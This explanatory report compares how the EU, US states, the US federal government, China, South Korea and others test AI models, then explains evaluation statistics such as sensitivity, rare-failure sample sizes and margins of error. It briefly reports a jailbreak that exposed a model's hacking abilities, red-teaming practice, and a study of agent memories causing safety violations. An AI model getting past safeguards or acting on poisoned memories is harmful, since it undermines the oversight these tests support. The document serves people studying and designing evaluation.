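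New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, so it too covers developers with revenue above $500 million and relies on published frameworks. Like California's law, it does not require an outside audit. Ziosi describes Illinois's framework as similar to California's SB 53 and inspired by it. All three states have rules on reporting serious incidents.

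### Federal tests of hacking ability

The US government was already testing models by agreement with developers before 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so its evaluators can measure what a model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards.

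In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities, and in June President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The process also sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

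A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. This early access is meant to let operators of power grids or banks use a powerful model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have it.

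*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had met its deadline. That day, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but the White House did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private. It does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and logs record who uses it.

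Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This should make the results more relevant, because a developer can change a model a lot in its last months of training. But it also leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find, and a developer that submits a finished model 30 days before its planned launch will be reluctant to retrain it.

According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the NSA wants access to all AI models, but its deputy director did not disclose which companies were taking part in the programme. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the industry it covers.

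### What follows from a bad result

The order uses the hacking threshold to identify models that the government wants to see early, and a model that crosses it has not failed a test. The order sets no penalty for refusing early access, and it expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release.

Events in June 2026 made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that the privately deployed Mythos version lacked. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, which removed Fable from public access. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the department acted because a jailbreak had exposed Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic addressed the weakness, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and users regained access the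 next day. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. A company that has watched a rival lose access to its market will find it hard to refuse a request. The Center, a left-leaning policy institute, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It mainly objects that the government acted without public criteria, disclosure or a clear way to challenge its decisions in court.

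The delays were short, at 18 days for Fable and 12 for GPT-5.6, and in Fable's case the government acted on a specific weakness. Although both cases came before the framework was complete and so do not show how it works in practice, they show that the government can respond to a bad result with powers from outside the testing programme. A developer deciding whether to submit a model has to consider that possibility and cannot look up which result would trigger it.

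### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would change this arrangement. Any that have not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. It would require a developer to publish and follow a risk framework if, over three years, the developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial stake in the developer would check whether it had followed the framework. Such an audit can find that the developer skipped a test it promised, but may miss a danger for which the framework contains no test.

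For developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. No test can measure that balance directly, because it compares broad economic benefits with rare disasters.

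The bill gives these assessors a strong reason to look for failures. An assessor loses its licence if the models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is one of the few provisions in any framework that penalises a tester for missing a failure. It could also make assessors too cautious, because they could lose their licence for missing a danger but would face no penalty if a useful model stayed unreleased.

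Representative Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, report each year on whether the assessors remain independent of the AI industry.

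A 2025 Senate bill would make government testing compulsory. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers who failed to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, covers emergencies instead of testing. It would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models and would allow the Homeland Security Department to order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

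The draft Great American AI Act would combine a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the Act passed in that form, it could suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois now require.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Must the developer test? | Must outsiders test or audit? | What can follow from a bad result? |
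|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Yes | Under the Code, yes, with two exemptions | The developer must delay or restrict release, and the Commission can order a restriction or withdrawal |
| California: SB 53 | It must publish and follow its own framework | No | The developer applies its own framework |
| US: Executive Order 14409 | No | The government tests if the developer agrees | Early government access; the order gives no power to block release |
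| US: FRONTIER Act (pending) | It would have to publish and follow its own framework | Yes, every year, with a further assessment for the largest developers | A licensed assessor would prescribe corrective action |

### The case for compulsory outside tests

A developer that has spent billions on a model and expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to stop testing early. An outside tester has no such reason if its income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Voluntary agreements can still achieve a lot, as CAISI's 40 evaluations and its access to models without safeguards show. But they cover only developers that agree, and a developer that dislikes the results can decline to renew. A legal duty would cover reluctant developers too, and could specify how much time and access testers get.

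It is uncertain how much this would help detect failures. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not the number of problems they found that developers had missed, which would be the best evidence for or against a mandate.

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. If an annual audit cost $5 million, an illustrative figure, three audits would equal 1.5% of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for covering a developer, and 0.15% of its $10 billion threshold for involving licensed assessors. Delay probably matters more, because twenty business days is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks or months. Developers can reduce the delay by letting outsiders start testing a nearly finished version while internal tests continue, then repeating the most important tests on the final version. Cost is a stronger objection for smaller companies, which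 the EU's Code allows to seek support from the AI Office.

Some secrecy makes tests better. If developers could see the questions in a hacking benchmark, they could train their models on them. A published set of difficult attacks could also help criminals. But the US government has also kept its rules secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the voluntary framework. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that smaller developers complained that they could not see the rules.

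A government could keep the test questions secret while publishing who is covered, how long a review takes and what happens afterwards. If it also keeps the results secret, nobody outside government can compare the tests' predictions with later incidents.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for funding. They already have secure facilities and could handle classified tests, which answers part of the secrecy objection. The Federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money.

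The shortage of evaluators is the most serious practical obstacle. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the Trump administration had not hired the experts needed for model reviews and was relying on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to test these models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them. If a mandate took effect before there were enough evaluators, the tests would probably be shallow but carry official approval, which could be worse than no tests if customers and ministers relied on them. The shortage is a reason to start with the few largest developers and to fund evaluators first. It is a weaker reason never to have a mandate, since a legal duty would also create steady demand for evaluators and encourage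 more people to train.

### The UK, Australia and access to foreign models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers. No UK law requires companies to submit models for testing, and in early December 2026 ministers opposed creating such a duty. A proposal in Australia would make independent evaluations mandatory.

Both countries get most of their leading models from American companies. If faced with a mandate, a company could delay a launch in Australia, or skip the country, instead of handing over an unreleased model. The US government does not face this risk with its own developers. The threat is more credible against a small market than against the EU, where a company would give up far more revenue by staying away. A mandate that accepted evaluations already done for another government or for the EU's Code would cost developers less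 and give them less reason to leave.

Recognising American tests would be difficult at present because the benchmarks are classified. It is also unclear whether the American framework would let a developer give a foreign government early access. Axios reported in August that nobody had settled whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, and Conner still listed sharing models with them as an open question in October. A developer could therefore face an Australian law that required access before release and an American request not to grant it. Australia could avoid this conflict by requiring the evaluation at release, when the model is no longer secret, but Australians would then have to wait for the results or use the model without them.

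A country that doesn't mandate testing can still lose access to a model. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June, and users worldwide regained access only on 1 July, though foreign testing laws played no part. A government that tests models itself at least has its own evidence about a model when another government withdraws or restores it.

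## China's fixed pass marks, other national rules and international standards, compared

The EU and California let developers choose their own pass marks for most tests, while China's government publishes numerical ones. Before a chatbot opens to the Chinese public, at least 90% of its answers to a sample of risky questions should be free of 31 listed kinds of harm. This threshold comes from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Its forerunner was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the forerunner set the benchmark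 for the security assessment that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require.

The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, so companies are not formally required to follow it. But regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company complies with binding laws, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft this one, along with universities and state bodies. These companies know what a model can achieve, but they also had a reason to favor pass marks they could meet.

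### The questions and the pass marks

The provider builds its own test from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which covers every language and type of content that the service offers and is updated at least once a month. The bank must cover all 31 risks. Eight violate what the standard calls socialist core values, and range from inciting subversion of the state to promoting terrorism, pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are grossly wrong content and unhelpful content in services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

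Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 870.

The standard also has rules for training data. Before collecting text from a website or another source, the provider must sample the source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the provider samples the text again, then filters everything it keeps. The main numerical tests are as follows.

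| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
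| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a separate bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark is in the body of the standard. The other marks in the table and all the sample sizes come from an appendix of reference methods, so regulators presumably have more room to accept a different test.

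The requirement in the last row prevents a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would score 100% on the risky questions, because a refusal contains nothing harmful, but it would be useless. The questions that a model should answer include sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every mention of them. A specialised model may leave out topics unrelated to its field, but those topics then go into the bank of questions it must refuse.

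### What a pass leaves open

Every provider must meet the same pass mark, but each writes its own test questions. A provider that writes 2,000 blunt requests for extremist slogans will score higher than one that disguises the same requests as fiction, even if both use the same model. The standard also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and it does not bar those questions from the final test. A model could therefore pass partly because it was trained on questions that appear in the test.

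The 90% pass mark also applies to an average over all the risks. If a bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of the 50. A model that failed all 25 and got everything else right would score 97.5%. A model could fail every question in four categories of this size and still reach 90%. Separate pass marks for each category would prevent this but would require larger samples.

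The test questions are deliberately riskier than most users' questions, so failures on this test do not predict what users will see. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing, so the score does not account for filters that might block a bad answer. A good score therefore does not show that the filters work.

The standard sets no pass mark for ordinary accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, and assessors check that these measures exist, so a general chatbot that often gives the wrong date for a battle could easily pass. The standard also sets no maximum success rate for deliberate attacks, though providers must monitor inputs for injected instructions and other malicious content.

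Software that judges the answers also makes mistakes. In September 2026, a certification centre in Shanghai opened a public testing platform, mainly to help smaller companies. According to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), an announcement from the city's economy and information commission, the platform is at least 95% accurate in judging whether an output breaks the rules. An error rate of 5% can still change a result, because the pass mark allows only 10% of answers to be bad. Suppose 92% of a model's answers are acceptable and the software misjudges 5% of good and bad answers alike. The model would score about 88% and fail. If the software still misjudged 5% of all answers, but only by accepting bad ones, a model with 86% acceptable answers would score 91% and pass. The requirement that people also check 1,000 answers is a useful safeguard against both errors.

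### From test results to registration

A company might offer the Chinese public a chatbot that helps job seekers write résumés. If the chatbot calls another company's approved model without altering it, the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, registers the application. If the company retrains the model or runs its own copy, it generally needs a full filing. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, describes these requirements. A tool that only a company's employees use is generally exempt.

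For a full filing, the provider submits a safety assessment containing its test results to the provincial CAC office. Officials may then test the live product, so the provider has to supply working accounts. Sabio reports that applications are often delayed because the product does not match the paperwork, for instance when a safeguard described in the assessment is missing or ineffective. This official testing is an advantage over the EU's self-assessment for hiring software, which does not require any official to try the product before it is first sold.

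The CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. Sabio gives 988 and 598 for the end of June. Judging how much the tests catch would require figures for rejected applications and for faults that providers had to fix, but the notice includes neither. Providers must display a filing or registration number in the product, but the number does not show the model's test score.

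A service that skips the process risks removal. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns of enforcement sweeps against unfiled services, especially those that have many users or generate illegal content. The most serious violations of the revised Cybersecurity Law can cost an organisation up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. By comparison, China Briefing cites quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for help with a filing.

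After release, the provider must keep monitoring the service, fix the problems it finds, and repeat its safety assessment after important model updates. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### What changed in 2026

Sabio still called GB/T 45654 the current technical baseline in August 2026, and that year's changes added to it. Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July and require risk assessment and content monitoring throughout a product's life, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. AI companions must also undergo a security assessment by the CAC once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, according to Chambers. Tying a test to growth makes sense because a rare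 failure affects more people as a service expands.

Also on 15 July, the standards committee published a draft method for grading AI applications into five risk levels, based on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. China Briefing suggests that heavier assessment duties could later apply to the higher levels. That would bring China's rules closer to the EU's, under which duties already depend on what a system is for.

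During 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect models and services that had already completed filing or registration. The bureau found that most operators had concentrated on preventing unacceptable outputs and could not show that they controlled what happened to outputs and data afterwards. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reported on 6 December that the bureau had concluded that filing is an admission procedure and does not prove safety.

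The bureau did not publish the number of inspections or list the faults, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from its findings. But the findings fit the design of the standard. Its numerical tests cover content, and assessors check most other requirements, including monitoring and security audits, by looking for documents and records. The bureau said the most common forms of superficial compliance were security equipment that nobody used and rules that nobody followed. An assessor who checks only that a monitoring policy exists can easily miss both.

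### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea has a broad AI law with hardly any detail on tests. The AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides the duties into transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact AI. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials called the frontier requirements a world first, although the EU's Article 55 had applied since August 2025.

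Article 32 of the Act sets the frontier requirements, which apply to what the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* calls "high-performance" AI. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. The Act gives no question bank or pass mark. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes the threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, from a notice about the draft decree. It is unclear whether the signed decree kept this threshold. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the signed decree left out the draft's safety provisions, but other accounts still use 10²⁶ as the threshold.

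High-impact AI includes systems used in hiring, so the résumé ranker would probably qualify. Its provider would need human oversight, records of its safety measures and a plan to protect users. Cooley notes that operators must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product. A company can meet this duty without measuring how often its ranker makes mistakes.

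Enforcement has started gently. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported a grace period of at least a year for both fact-finding investigations and fines. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, however, only fines wait until January 2027, and the ministry can already inspect companies and order corrections. The article puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model and would do far less damage than an order to suspend a service.

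Japan relies on guidance for AI testing. Its 2025 law on AI promotion asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and has no fines for failing to test. Japan's AI Safety Institute published two testing guides in 2024, neither of which sets a score that a system must reach. One lists aspects of a system to evaluate, including robustness, security and control of harmful output. The other explains how to plan and carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack the whole system before release and again during operation.

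Singapore provides software for testing AI. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, tests conventional machine-learning models, such as one that approves loans, for fairness, robustness and explainability. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, lets developers run benchmarks and attacks on language models. Companies choose which tests to run and decide what result is good enough. Free tools remove one excuse for not testing, and they help different companies measure the same thing in the same way. Singapore also tests with other governments. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* mentions joint trials with South Korea that tested whether AI agents leak data.

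### International frameworks and standards

NIST's voluntary 2023 risk-management framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", which covers most of the testing, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results generalise, and evaluate the system's security. They should also test in realistic conditions, involve independent testers and monitor the system in use. Organisations choose the metrics and decide what results are acceptable.

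The generative AI profile that NIST added in 2024 covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, including red-teaming by experts and by members of the public. It warns that tests before release may be inadequate or may not match the setting where a system is used. For example, passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not establish that a model is reliable in that profession.

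The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards for AI, several of which concern testing. They do quite different jobs:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is about management. An organisation must define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and the criteria it uses. Auditors can certify the organisation, but the certificate says nothing about how often a particular model is right.
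- ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It specifies how to measure and report their performance so that comparisons are fair. For the ranker, a comparable rule would stop a provider from reporting a score on easy pairs beside a rival's score on hard ones.
- The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys the methods, and Part 2 (2023) deals with formal ones, which can prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a defined range. Such a proof covers cases that no tester tried, but only inside that range.
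- ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) adapts general software-testing standards to AI. Testers identify the main risks, then choose tests of the data, the model and the whole system to match.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) recommends that developers of the most advanced AI use internal and independent external testing, including red-teaming, and monitor for vulnerabilities and misuse after release. Developers can report what they do through a scheme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The code has no pass mark and no penalty.

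States that ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, must require testing "where appropriate" before a system's first use and after significant modifications. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each state decide how to address risks from other private companies. A developer would have to look to national law to find out which test to run.

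### Fixed numbers, chosen thresholds and disclosure

A fixed number is easy to enforce. The provider cannot lower the mark after seeing a disappointing result, and a small company knows its target without hiring a consultant to justify one. Some consistency also reassures the public. But one number cannot suit every use. A 10% rate of objectionable answers to provocative questions may do little harm in a poetry generator but would be alarming in a chatbot that advises people considering suicide.

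The EU avoids this problem by letting the provider of a high-risk system set its own threshold. The provider of the résumé ranker probably knows better than an official how serious the ranker's errors are, but it also profits from a low threshold.

California relies mainly on disclosure, which makes test methods easy to update. But disclosure works best when customers can refuse the product or an official can act on the information. A job applicant, for example, usually has no say in which system an employer buys to rank candidates.

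The choice of questions may matter more than the pass mark. Two Chinese services that both score 93% may have taken tests of very different difficulty. If an independent laboratory kept a secret set of questions and drew new ones for each applicant, scores would be comparable and harder to inflate. This would suit hazards that nearly all chatbots share, such as requests for help making a bomb, but would work less well for accuracy, because a hospital's chatbot and a bank's need different questions.

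Countries can share test methods without adopting the same laws. *A five-step roadmap* argues that standardised evaluations would make it cheaper to operate across borders even if only some countries made them compulsory. A German regulator and a Singaporean company could then use the same robustness test but set different pass marks.

The EU's high-risk rules make it easier than the others do to learn whether tests predict failures, because providers must declare accuracy levels that users can compare with their own experience. A Chinese filing number allows no such comparison, and a Californian summary of catastrophic risks covers events that may be too rare to count.

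The table sets out how the main arrangements differ. "Developer" includes the EU's providers.

| Framework | Binding? | Who is covered | Who tests | Who sets the pass mark | Adversarial testing | Duties after release | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of listed uses such as hiring, and of AI in some regulated products | Developer; an outside body assesses some systems | Developer | Must address relevant attacks; no fixed test | Monitoring and incident reports | No lawful sale; authorities can order withdrawal |
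| EU, most capable models | Yes; the Code is voluntary | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developer, plus outsiders under the Code, with exceptions | Developer, which reports to the AI Office under the Code | Required | Continued risk assessment and incident reports | Delay or restriction; the Commission can order withdrawal |
| US state laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Developer | Developer, in its published framework | If the framework promises it | Incident reports | Developer applies its framework; California can fine it for breaking its promises |
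| US federal framework | No | Developers of closed models that agree to take part | Government | Government; the threshold is classified | Tests of hacking ability | None published | Early government access; the order gives no power to block release |
| China | Filing is binding; the standard is recommended | Generative AI services open to the public | Developer; officials may test the product | Government | Risky questions; no pass mark for attacks | Monitoring, and reassessment after major updates | No filing number; possible suspension or removal |
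| South Korea | Yes, but fines are deferred | High-impact AI and the largest models | Developer | No fixed mark | No specific test | Risk management and incident response | Possible corrective orders, and later fines |
| NIST and ISO/IEC | No, unless a law or contract requires them | Any organisation that adopts them | The organisation, sometimes with outside assessors | The organisation | NIST recommends it | Monitoring | Usually none; an organisation can lose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |

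## Measuring accuracy: metrics, thresholds and the number of test cases

Whether the government or the provider sets the pass mark, someone has to run the test and decide if the system passed. Suppose the seller of the résumé ranker adds a tool that flags applications likely to contain a false professional qualification, so a recruiter can check them.

### From test cases to a verdict

The provider first defines the population, the full set of cases that the result should describe. Here it might be all applications for nursing jobs next year at the hospitals that will use the tool. Next year's applications don't exist yet, so the provider draws a random sample of last year's and assumes that little will change. It then labels each application by asking the issuing body whether the qualification is genuine.

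The tool gives each application a score and flags those above a cut-off. Four metrics are common for a tool of this kind:

- Sensitivity is the share of false qualifications that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of genuine qualifications that it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are right.
- Area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen false qualification gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

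Before the test, the provider sets a minimum sensitivity of 85%. The tool then flags 90 of 100 false qualifications. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from about 83% to 94%. Since this includes values below 85%, the provider cannot be confident that the tool meets the minimum. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing medical and other decision tools, allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. As with the ranker, a larger test could give a clear result. The tool would pass if it flagged 450 out of 500.

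### Why a good score can mislead

If 2% of applications contain a false qualification, the provider would have to check about 25,000 applications to find 500. Collecting 500 known false qualifications and adding 500 genuine ones takes much less work. This mixture can give sound estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the positive predictive value will be wrong for any employer whose applicants are mostly honest.

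The table shows what happens if sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Test set, half false | Hospital, 2% false |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| False qualifications flagged | 450 of 500 | 180 of 200 |
| Genuine qualifications flagged | 50 of 500 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | About 16% |

The tool is 90% accurate in both columns, but a recruiter who expects nine in ten flags to be right will wrongly suspect 980 honest nurses. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate at the hospital.

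*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a language model to detect safety violations caused by an AI agent's stored memories, then had a person check 855 cases. The model caught all 81 real violations but also wrongly flagged 80 of the other 774 cases. Its specificity was about 90%, yet about half its flags were wrong because most cases contained no violation. Its flags implied a violation rate of 19%, when the true rate was 9.5%.

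The provider could raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more false qualifications. AUC doesn't help much in choosing a cut-off because it summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' data sets, with 99,492 records from US hospitals, moving the cut-off changed up to 49.1% of decisions.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

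If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that no test shows the failure. The table applies the formula to a system that people use 10 million times a day.

| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tests | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures per day in use |
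|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | About 300,000 | 100 |

A test of 10,000 cases would probably miss a failure in the last row, which would then happen about 100 times on the first day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight published test suites. The largest had 2,100 questions, which is ample for detecting a harm that appears in one answer in 100 but far too few for the rarest harms. Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks to detect the rarest harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

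If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *p*, the failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day in a system used 10 million times a day. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a study of AI-written engineering models, reports its results this way. All 604 of its runs succeeded, and it gives the failure rate as below about 0.5% for cases like those it tested.

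Discovering a failure takes fewer tests than estimating how often it happens. If 10,000 tests turn up one failure, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. At 10 million uses a day, that is between 25 and 5,600 failures a day, so the provider has little idea how many people the fault will affect.

These calculations also assume that test results are independent. Test writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 questions provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

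Language models complicate measurement because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models on the same prompts up to 100 times. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few repeats and settled at a higher level only after more. Evaluators therefore need to specify whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

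### The margin of error on a 90% pass

China's standard for chatbots requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 risky questions. For a chatbot that scores exactly 90%, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 88% to 92%.

Luck can therefore affect whether a system near the pass mark passes. A chatbot whose true rate is 89% has about a 17% chance of passing. If its provider can draw five fresh samples and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 60%. A regulator that wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90% would have to require a score of about 92%.

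Published comparisons of models often omit the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating it, reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

The margin of error also depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the 1,000 questions come from a bank of 2,000 and the provider wants to measure accuracy only on that bank, the margin shrinks from 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points, because the provider has already tested half of it. For all the risky questions that the bank is meant to represent, the margin is still at least 1.9 points.

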